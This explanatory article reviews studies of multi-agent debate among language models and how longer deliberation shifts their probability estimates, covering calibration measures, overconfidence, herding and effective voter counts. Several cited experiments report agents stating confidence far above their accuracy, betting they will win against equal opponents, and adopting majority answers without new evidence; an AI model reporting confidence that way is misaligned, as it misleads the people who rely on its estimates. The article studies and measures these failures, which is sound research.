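# How deliberation length shifts probability estimates in debates among language models

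## What does it mean for deliberation to shift a probability?

In multi-agent debate, several language model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, over one or more rounds. Each agent is a running copy of a model, and the agents may run the same model or different ones. Developers adopted debate to improve answers to problems in mathematics and general knowledge. Researchers now also apply it to questions whose answer is a probability, such as how likely a claim is to be true or an event to happen. Debate is one of several ways to have models use more computation before giving a final answer. A single model can also reason at greater length or answer the same question many times.

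Suppose a panel puts a claim at 80% when its members first answer and at 95% after four rounds of debate. The agents may have caught one another's mistakes, in which case 95% is the better figure. Or they may have read one argument three times and counted it as three arguments. Someone who relies on the panel can't tell from the two figures alone which of these happened, and so which figure to believe. They also need to know what the agents did between the two estimates and, above all, how often claims of this kind turn out to be true.

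### How a debate runs

The procedure goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In round 1 every agent answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, which makes round 2, and it can repeat this step as often as the designer likes. (Several papers number the independent answer 0; it is round 1 here throughout.)

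One of their examples asks how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 1, one agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225, while the other correctly answered 595. In round 2, the first agent adopted the correct number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. In round 3, it wrote that it agreed with 595 but showed no new working, so a reader can't tell whether it checked the sum or deferred to the other agent.

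Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds, using the ChatGPT of the time. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote without debate 69%, and debate 82%. Revision prompts that made agents less likely to change their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Some designers now include such instructions, as in the prompt for *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which tells agents not to switch merely because others disagree.

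A debate needs a rule for turning the agents' last-round answers into one answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main methods: a majority vote, a judge, and consensus, where the debate ends once nobody objects. Nearly all systems also stop after a fixed number of rounds. When agents give probabilities, an average can replace the vote. Unlike a vote, an average reflects the difference between an agent at 60% and an agent at 99%. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models give a probability for every answer option in each of four rounds, and averaged the three models' probabilities with equal weight.

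A debate produces many answers and lets agents read them. Self-consistency leaves out the reading. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), one model reasons through a question step by step many times, with some randomness in the wording and without seeing its other attempts, and the most common final answer is used. With 40 samples, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, so a good part of the apparent benefit of debate may come from asking more than once.

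Revision also has an effect of its own. When Du and colleagues had a single agent reconsider its answer without seeing any others, accuracy rose from 67% to 72% on arithmetic and fell from 64% to 58% on a broad set of exam questions. To separate this effect from that of debate, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a reflection control, in which agents receive the same message as in the debate, without the other agents' responses, for the same number of rounds. The paper reports every effect of debate as a difference from this control. If confidence rises as steeply in the control as in the debate, the other agents did not cause the rise.

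### What "longer" can mean

Deliberation length can mean at least four things: the number of rounds, the number of samples, the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes before its answer), or the amount of text each agent reads. These don't all change together. Three agents in four rounds write twelve answers, so the natural comparison by number of samples is self-consistency with twelve samples. But debaters also read earlier answers, and if the program passes on the whole transcript, each agent has nine to read by round 4. Wang, Xie and colleagues passed on only a summary of the previous round, which keeps the amount each agent reads per round roughly constant however long the debate lasts.

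The reading matters because it may bring in new information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents on 100 prediction-market questions. They held the model, tools, prompt template and maximum reply length constant. They let total computation vary and reported it, and a pipeline of successive stages used about 3.6 times as many tokens as three agents answering separately. They fixed the tools and sources in response to an earlier critique that if one arrangement gives its agents more information, its results can't be credited to the arrangement. The same applies to confidence. Looking something up in round 3 gives a panel an obvious reason to move to 95%, but a panel that only reviewed its own arguments needs another reason, such as finding a flaw in one of them.

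In a 50-question pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), unanimous agreement rose sharply at first and had largely levelled off by round 4. Rounds added after that mostly extend a discussion among agents who already agree.

### Reading a probability off a model

"The panel says 95%" can describe three different measurements.

- **Stated confidence** is the number a model writes when asked. A typical prompt, printed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model the question and its own answer and requests a score from 0 to 100.
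- **Token probability** comes from inside the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An experimenter can read off the probability of the answer itself. In a variant known as P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, and the probability of the word "True" serves as the confidence.
- **Vote share** is the fraction of samples, or of agents, that give the same answer.

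Stated confidence is coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values across a whole dataset of short texts to classify, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. A move to 95% may therefore reflect how often the model reports that number, rather than a measured change in confidence. The wording of the request also adds noise. When Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, reworded the request without changing its meaning or the answers being scored, scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average.

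Token probabilities are finer-grained but depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability of answers that five open models had already given on four datasets. The mean probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The study varied instructions, not debate transcripts, so the effect may differ in size in debates. But the preceding text also changes every round of a debate, so token probabilities from rounds 1 and 4 are measured under different conditions.

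Vote share is unreliable when the voters share a misconception, though it looks the most objective of the three measures. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people each drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check on later Claude models showed the same pattern. Vote share is also very crude with three agents, because the leading answer can only have a share of one third, two thirds or 100%, and a share of 100% does not imply certainty.

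These measurements can differ widely on the same questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers. It is not yet clear which measurement best predicts correctness. On Meyer and colleagues' 100 trivia questions, stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, while agreement among three extra samples did so less than 80% of the time. In Ding's 50-question comparison on much harder material, vote share tracked correctness slightly better than the other two measurements, but the margins of error were too wide to separate them. A study of deliberation length should therefore use one measurement, taken the same way, at every round.

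The tone of a transcript is a poor measure of how much a debate shifted the agents' answers or probabilities. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of friendly replies and in 10 to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of panel, agents ended with the option they started with in more than 90% of comparisons. In the two models whose token probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the option an agent already held barely moved within a turn.

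### When a shift is an improvement

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events or answers turn out true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Overconfidence means that stated confidence is higher than the observed rate of being right. It is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single false claim made at 95% confidence is not evidence of overconfidence, because one in twenty such claims should be false.

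Three measures recur in the experiments:

- The **Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced it for weather forecasts.
- **Log loss** is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be the case. It punishes confident mistakes much harder. If a false claim goes from 95% to 99.9%, its Brier penalty rises from 0.90 to just under 1, and its log loss from 3.0 to 6.9.
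- **Expected calibration error** sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

Suppose a panel rates 100 claims at 80% in round 1, and 80 of them are true. The panel is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. After the debate, it rates all 100 at 95%, but the number of true claims is still 80. Its score worsens to 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825, and it is now overconfident by 15 points.

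Suppose instead that the debate sorted 600 claims that all started at 80%, of which 480 are true. Sorting has to lower some probabilities as well as raise others. The debate raises 500 claims to 95%, and 475 of those, or 95%, are true. It lowers the other 100 to 5%, and 5 of those are true. The Brier score is now 0.0475.

| | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
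| Round 1: all at 80%, 80% true | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After debate: all at 95%, 80% true | 0.1825 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| After debate: sorted into 95% and 5%, both calibrated | 0.0475 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two versions look the same to someone who follows only one of the claims that went up, because its probability rises from 80% to 95% in both. This movement away from 50% is an extremity shift, and by itself it does not show overconfidence.

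Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a decomposition of the Brier score that quantifies this difference. The score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus a calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate true claims from false ones. The uncertainty here is always 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The blanket move to 95% adds a calibration error of 0.15² = 0.0225 and no discrimination. The sorting adds no calibration error, and its discrimination term lowers the score by 0.1125. Expected calibration error alone can't distinguish the panel that sorted the claims from the panel that said 80% to everything, because it is zero for both. It also depends on how token probabilities are normalised. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that one normalisation choice changed it by 0.149 on average, about as much as the blanket move to 95% does.

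In the sorted case, the average probability over all 600 claims is still 80%. A panel that is calibrated on a fixed set of claims both before and after a debate must have the same average both times, so if the average rises, the panel was underconfident before or is overconfident now. This reasoning does not apply when agents rate whatever answer they currently hold, because they can replace wrong answers with right ones, which raises the average even if they stay calibrated.

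Whether to believe the panel's 80% from round 1 or its 95% from round 4 depends on how often claims given those probabilities in each round have come true. Checking this requires a record of earlier questions, scored at both rounds. If the estimates from both rounds match the actual rates, the later one is more useful when round 4 better separates true claims from false ones.

### Herding and group polarization

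Herding means that agents adopt an answer because others hold it, so their agreement carries less independent information than their number suggests. It can occur with or without overconfidence, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and the facts. If three agents at 40%, 60% and 80% all settle on 60% out of deference, their spread falls to zero and their average stays the same. If such claims come true 60% of the time, no agent is overconfident, but a reader would be wrong to treat the three matching figures as three separate pieces of evidence. A narrow spread doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Among the questions on which the agents of Wang, Xie and colleagues disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

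Group polarization occurs when a group's average position moves further in the direction it already leaned after discussion. Psychologists have observed it in groups of people, and a panel that goes from 80% to 95% fits the description. Unlike overconfidence, polarization is defined without reference to outcomes, so a group can polarize over a question of taste or policy that has no correct answer. A group can also polarize towards the truth. If 95 of the 100 claims had been true, the panel that moved each from 80% to 95% would have both polarized and become better calibrated.

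## Does stated confidence rise as the debate goes on?

Stated confidence rises during the debate in most experiments that record it more than once. Whether the agents also become more overconfident depends on their accuracy, and few experiments measure both confidence and accuracy over the same rounds.

### Betting on one's own victory

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. Each debate had two models and three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing). After each of its speeches, a model bet between 0 and 100 on winning the debate and explained the bet in a private note. To encourage restraint, the prompt asked the model to think of the bet as dollars.

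Both models wrote their openings at the same time, so they placed their first bets before reading any opposing argument. By their last bets, each had read the opponent's opening and rebuttal but not its closing speech.

The experiment had four set-ups with 60 debates in each. In one, the opponents were different models. In the other three, each model faced a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that its opponent was equally capable. In one of those three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another, they could see each other's bets.

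| Opponents | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies that knew the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

These averages are too high regardless of which side won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances add up to 100%, and calibrated bets would average 50% across both sides in every round. In debates between different models, the average bet was 23 points too high after the opening and 33 points too high after the closing.

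This reasoning is useful because the verdicts were unreliable. The panel of AI judges gave the Opposition about 70% of the wins, the judges disagreed with one another, and the same judge could reach different verdicts on the same debate. None of this explains the confidence in excess of 50, because a model that knew the judges favored the Opposition could sensibly bet 70 when opposing a motion and 30 when proposing it, and the average would still be 50.

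Prasad and Nguyen call the rise "anti-Bayesian", arguing that opposing arguments should moderate extreme confidence. The term is a little too strong for any single debater, who may reasonably become more confident after reading a weak rebuttal. But one side's chances can improve only if the other's get worse, so calibrated opponents can't both become more confident on average.

The bets spread out as the models grew more overconfident. In debates between different models, their standard deviation rose from 7.9 points after the opening to 10.1 after the closing. Human debaters also overrate themselves, but much less uniformly. Prasad and Nguyen cite work by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

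The experiment provides little direct evidence about how confident a panel would be when estimating whether a claim is true. The models argued for sides that the experimenters had assigned, and their bets on winning reflected how they judged their own speeches and expected a judge to react. They could be overconfident about winning without being overconfident about the facts, just as a lawyer can be too sure of winning a case without being too sure that the client is innocent.

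Confidence may have risen because each model bet straight after its own speech, when its own case was the last thing in the transcript. But the model's own speeches made up a shrinking share of the transcript: one out of one at the first bet, two out of three at the second and three out of five at the third. If the balance of speeches were what mattered, confidence should have fallen. Writing one more speech in defence of a position may be enough to raise confidence in it. Testing this would take a reflection control in which a model writes three speeches and never sees an opponent's. Confidence rose over the rounds, but without this control it is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the opponent.

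The size of the rise also depended on the instructions. When copies of a model knew the odds were even, their opening bets averaged 50.0, and o3-mini bet exactly 50 every time. The average still rose by 5.8 points after the rebuttal, but the further rise of 1.3 points after the closing was too small to distinguish from chance. When the prompt asked models to think through why they would win and also why their opponent could win, bets rose from 67.0 to 70.1 over the whole debate. Bets rose by more, 6.7 points from a similar starting level, when models believed they faced a highly skilled debater that was in fact a copy of themselves.

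Prasad and Nguyen also tried a fourth round, but most of the models struggled to stay coherent over the longer transcript, and the test was inconclusive. The steady rise in the table covers only three rounds, so it doesn't show where confidence would level off.

### Agents that can change their answers

In most multi-agent debates, agents try to find the right answer and may change their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, which covered subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents. These used open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion. On most tasks other than programming, agents gave a confidence score with every answer and saw one another's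 scores from round 2 on. The debate stopped when the agents agreed or after five rounds.

From the first round to the last, confidence rose by 5.5 points in debates that ended with a right answer and by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong one. Final confidence averaged 93.1% in the debates that ended right and 89.3% in those that ended wrong. If these averages cover the same debates as the gains, the debates that ended wrong also started with lower confidence, at 78.8% compared with 87.6%.

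| Debates that ended | First round | Last round | Rise | Share of the distance to 100% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 | 45% |
| Wrong | 78.9 | 89.3 | 10.5 | 50% |

Agents at 87.6% could gain at most 12.4 points, while agents at 78.9% could gain 21.1. Both groups gained almost the same share of the points available to them. The larger rise in wrong debates is therefore mostly a ceiling effect and doesn't show that debate favours false answers.

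Stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones as the debates went on. In the first round, it was 8.7 points higher in debates that would end with the right answer than in those that would end with a wrong one. By the last round, the difference was 3.8 points.

Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.6 points in debates that ended with the right answer and by 7.4 points in debates that ended with the wrong one.

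It is unclear whether overconfidence grew as well. Pitre and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the majority's answer in round 1 with that of the final answer on the six datasets that did not involve programming. Accuracy rose from 39% to 56%, more than confidence did, which would mean that overconfidence shrank during the debates. But a good part of the gain comes from the medical questions, where accuracy rose from 7% to 63%. Agents often gave no definite answer to these questions (half of the medical debates contained at least one "unknown"), so the round-1 figure is probably a poor measure of what they believed.

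Averaged equally across the other five datasets, accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, about as much as confidence did. By that measure, the agents were more than 30 points overconfident at the start and remained so. On the ethics questions, however, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. The confidence figures are not broken down by dataset, but if confidence rose on ethics as it did overall, debate made the agents noticeably more overconfident on those questions.

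These debates ended as soon as the agents agreed, so the experimenters did not control the number of rounds. Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, and longer ones 46%. The longer debates were presumably about harder questions, so comparing their confidence with that of short ones would confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty. Comparing the first and last rounds of the same debates avoids this problem, but it combines debates of two rounds with debates of five, and it again lacks a reflection control.

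### Ten copies and two controls

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did include such a control in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds, using three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3). The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions in five demanding subjects such as college physics and econometrics. Qwen answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems, and every other combination of model and question set used 100 questions. They ran everything three times.

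After an independent first round, the teams revised their answers twice under one of three conditions. In the debate, each agent read the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the reflection control, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, agents read reasoning about different problems, which shows the effect of irrelevant text.

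The table gives the results for individual agents in round 3. The right–wrong gap is how much more confident agents were when right than when wrong. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Overconfidence: debate | Reflection control | Unrelated text | Right–wrong gap: debate | Reflection control | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 41.8 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
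| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 83.7 | 60.6 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 52.4 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 35.2 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 39.9 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 40.9 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Agents were extremely overconfident in every condition. Compared with the reflection control, in which agents revised their answers alone, debate made overconfidence worse in three rows and better in three. Average stated confidence was within 1.6 points of the control in every row, so these differences came mostly from accuracy. In the worst case, Ministral on GSM-Hard, agents stated 98% confidence on average in both conditions, but they were right 14.4% of the time after debate and 37.3% of the time after revising alone.

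The experiment is a weak test of whether longer debate raises stated confidence, because two of the three models had hardly any room to rise. In round 1, the agents running Qwen and Ministral already stated 95% or more on average, whether they were right or wrong, and depending on the model, 79 to 96% of all scores were exactly 100. Llama's average started lower, at about 90%, and did not rise after three rounds of debate, when it was 89.3% on GSM-Hard and 84.7% on MMLU-Hard.

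It is a better test of whether confidence becomes less informative. In all six rows, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than in the reflection control, by about half on average. But reading arguments about some other question shrank the gap just as much as reading nine arguments about the question being debated. Persuasion by the other agents is therefore a doubtful explanation, and a longer prompt may be enough to shrink the gap. A longer prompt could also explain the narrowing that Pitre and colleagues found, since their study had neither a reflection control nor an unrelated-text control.

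### Stated confidence against vote share

The result is different when confidence is measured by vote share. Bertalanič and Fortuna report the average share of the ten agents that backed the most common answer, and how often that answer was right. Subtracting the accuracy from the average share shows how overconfident someone would be if they treated the vote share as the probability that the answer is right.

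| Model and questions | Vote share after debate | Share of team answers right | Excess after debate | Excess in reflection control | Excess with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 83.5 | 58.8 | 24.7 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 42.3 | 20.7 | 21.6 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 67.6 | 39.3 | 28.3 | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 90.1 | 60.7 | 29.4 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
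| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 83.5 | 62.0 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 79.6 | 45.0 | 34.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 |

Here debate did worse than both controls in every row, by more than 10 points in most comparisons. Unrelated text did not have this effect, so the content of the other agents' answers must be responsible. The agents' answers converged without a matching gain in the team's accuracy. A panel can therefore look better or worse calibrated after a debate, depending on whether one measures confidence by asking the agents for a number or by counting their votes.

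Vote shares from round 1 are also available for Qwen. On GSM-Hard, the leading answer's share of the votes rose from 58.4% in round 1 to 83.5% in round 3. In the reflection control, it rose more than half as much, to 73.0%, because agents that fix their own mistakes tend to arrive at the same correct answer. On MMLU-Hard, the share rose from 87.2% to 90.1% with debate and fell to 81.7% without it.

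Deliberation also became longer when agents read more text without extra rounds, and this increased agreement but not accuracy. In a further test with Qwen, each agent read text from two, four or all nine of the others. On MMLU-Hard, the vote share after three rounds was 81.6%, 85.4% and 90.1% respectively, while accuracy stayed at 60 to 61%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of this to herding, which they call conformity. On MMLU-Hard, between 70% and 86% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among the others in the previous round. On GSM-Hard, the figure was 73% for Qwen, 58% for Llama and 27% for Ministral. These percentages probably overstate how many agents switched to the majority's answer, because they seem to include agents that already held it. With unrelated text, the same measure was about 25% on MMLU-Hard, the rate expected by chance with four options. It reached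 95% in a preliminary run with a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so conformity may persist in larger models.

Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the reflection control, and the team's answer was less accurate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance.

### What accuracy does over further rounds

A rise in confidence would be justified if each round made the answers more accurate. Du and colleagues found such gains on arithmetic in their early work on debate, but later results are less encouraging. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several debate methods on 13 datasets. They tested the effect of extra rounds with two small models, using Llama 3.1 on competition mathematics and Qwen2.5-VL, which also takes images, on mathematical questions with pictures. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as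 the rounds went on, and on competition mathematics it fell slightly after the first few.

Adding agents raised accuracy more than adding rounds did. Going from two agents to six raised it from 53.4% to 56.6% on competition mathematics and from 66.6% to 70.2% on the questions with pictures, though not at every step. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 failed debates and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. Such reinforcement could raise confidence without improving accuracy, but they did not ask the agents for confidence scores, so they could not check whether confidence rose in those debates.

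If accuracy stays flat, any average rise in confidence is added overconfidence. Accuracy is flat by design in the betting experiment, since the two sides together always win half the time. On factual questions, accuracy can change between rounds, so it has to be checked in each case. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on GSM-Hard, Qwen's accuracy rose in every round, while Ministral's fell from 27.7% in round 1 to 18.3% in round 2 and recovered only to 20.7% in round 3. The same increase in confidence could have been justified for the Qwen team and badly misplaced for the Ministral team.

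The models in these studies are mostly small or old, and stronger ones may behave differently. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a considerably newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three agents in the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert debated for two rounds whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Across 1,950 examples from six benchmarks, agents that were confident in round 1 mostly stayed confident in round 2 (a correlation of 0.69), but their confidence in round 2 had little to do with whether they were correct (a correlation of 0.10).

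Ji doesn't report average confidence by round, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence rose as the debate went on. It does show severe overconfidence at the top of the scale. Verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time, less often than the 63% for verdicts with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%.

Confidence became better at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones during the debate. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time in round 1 and 60.6% in round 2. Chance would give 50%, so confidence went from almost useless to slightly useful for this purpose. This is the opposite of the shrinking gaps in the smaller models. The difference may come from the model, the roles or the task, and the experiment had no reflection control to help separate them.

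The debaters in this experiment had little reason to change their confidence, because all of them had the same evidence from the start. Ji measured how much the arguments in round 2 differed in meaning from those in round 1 and found that a typical round 2 argument added very little.

Token probabilities may behave differently from the confidence scores that agents write down. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tracked them in debates between a Constructor, which builds an argument, and an Auditor, which checks it. When the pair scored texts against a rubric, token confidence went through four phases rather than simply rising. It separated seriously flawed reasoning from the rest 80% of the time for the Constructor but only 63% for the Auditor, where chance would give 50%. Averaging confidence across agents with different roles can therefore obscure the more informative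 signal.

### A deliberation that improved calibration

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with contrary results. It tested Collaborative Calibration, a procedure designed to correct confidence, on models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which are now several generations old. On a set of trivia questions, both expected calibration error and the Brier score were clearly lower after deliberation than before.

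The procedure differs from an ordinary debate in almost every step. First, agents with different tools and methods, such as writing programs or searching for facts, answer the question and state their confidence. The system then groups their answers and assigns them to six new agents in proportion to how common each answer was. Each new agent argues for its assigned answer. The other agents rate the argument for consistency, clarity and concision, and look for unsupported premises, which another agent can check with a search engine.

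Each agent then reads one argument for its answer and one against it, along with the ratings and the number of agents on each side. It may change its answer, and it explains whether its confidence should change. It gives its final confidence score in response to a separate prompt.

Several of these steps could account for the improvement, but Yang and colleagues did not test them separately, so it isn't clear which mattered. Each agent always reads one argument for each answer, whereas in an ordinary debate with a large majority it would read many for one answer and few for any other. The fact-checking can also bring in information that no agent had at the start. There is only one exchange, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when this kind of deliberation goes on for longer.

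Collaborative Calibration's results were also more mixed against simpler methods than in the comparison before and after deliberation. The main alternative sampled six answers and combined stated confidence with how often the answers agreed. Across six sets of questions, Collaborative Calibration had the lower expected calibration error on five but the worse Brier score on four, one of them by only 0.002. On science questions, for example, its calibration error was 0.035 against 0.053, while its Brier score was 0.129 against 0.094. That combination usually indicates that a method is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

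The balanced reading is similar to a method used in Prasad and Nguyen's policy debates, where asking each side to consider why its opponent could win cut the rise in confidence by more than two thirds. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but in both, confidence rose less when each agent had to consider the case against its own position.

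## Do the agents herd, and what is their agreement then worth?

Agents that debate usually end up agreeing, partly because they read one another's answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agreement exceeded accuracy by more when ten copies of a model debated than when each copy revised its answer alone. Treating the final votes as a probability therefore requires knowing how many independent opinions they represent.

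### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question and all say yes. Yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true.

If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right 70% of the time, all three will be right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or about 93%. The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. One agent contributes ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and three contribute 2.54, or about 93% as a probability.

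If the second and third agents copied the first, they were bound to agree, and the chance that yes is correct is still 70%. The vote share is 100% in both cases.

Debates often produce something in between. For example, two agents say yes in round 1, and a third says no but then switches. In round 1, the no cancels one yes, which leaves one vote for yes and a probability of 70%. If the third agent switched only because it was outnumbered, the probability is still 70% after the switch. Without the round-1 answers, a reader can't tell this panel from one that agreed from the start, and may put the probability at 93% instead.

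### Counting effective voters

Batra and colleagues put a number on this loss. They mark each agent right or wrong on each question and estimate ρ, the correlation between the marks of different agents on the same question. It is 0 if one agent's mistake says nothing about whether the others are mistaken, and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. The effective number of independent voters is then

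n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If one agent's mark has variance v, the average of n independent marks has variance v/n, and the average of three correlated marks has variance v(1 + 2ρ)/3. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula. For a panel of k agents, it becomes k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to the statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965.

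An effective number of voters is not itself a probability, and turning it into one takes a further assumption. The simplest is that the three agents share a single answer in a fraction ρ of cases and answer independently in the rest. For agents that are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation | Effective voters | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% |
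| 0.21 | 2.10 | 83% |
| 0.30 | 1.87 | 80% |
| 0.49 | 1.51 | 76% |
| 0.97 | 1.02 | 70% |

Even agents that never communicate rarely make independent errors, the case in the table's top row. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A unanimous verdict from these three would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but only about 95% of the time under the assumption behind the table.

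Using models from different companies helped little. The frontier judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as they were among three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A debate therefore starts with far fewer independent judgments than agents.

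### What twelve exchanges do

Batra and colleagues ran three copies each of three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral and policy judgments, and whether to comply with risky requests. After answering independently, the copies of each model had three exchanges, or twelve on a subset of 600 questions. Each run had a matching reflection control.

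The table covers contested questions, on which the agents did not all agree in round 1. Each cell gives the number of effective voters for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, in that order. The middle row comes from the full set of questions, and the other two rows come from the 600 questions.

| | Debate | Reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| After one exchange (round 2) | 1.87, 1.51, 1.51 | not reported |
| After three exchanges (round 4) | 1.18, 1.33, 1.15 | 2.34, 2.25, 1.80 |
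| After twelve exchanges (round 13) | 1.02, 1.02, 1.07 | 2.10, 1.77, 1.70 |

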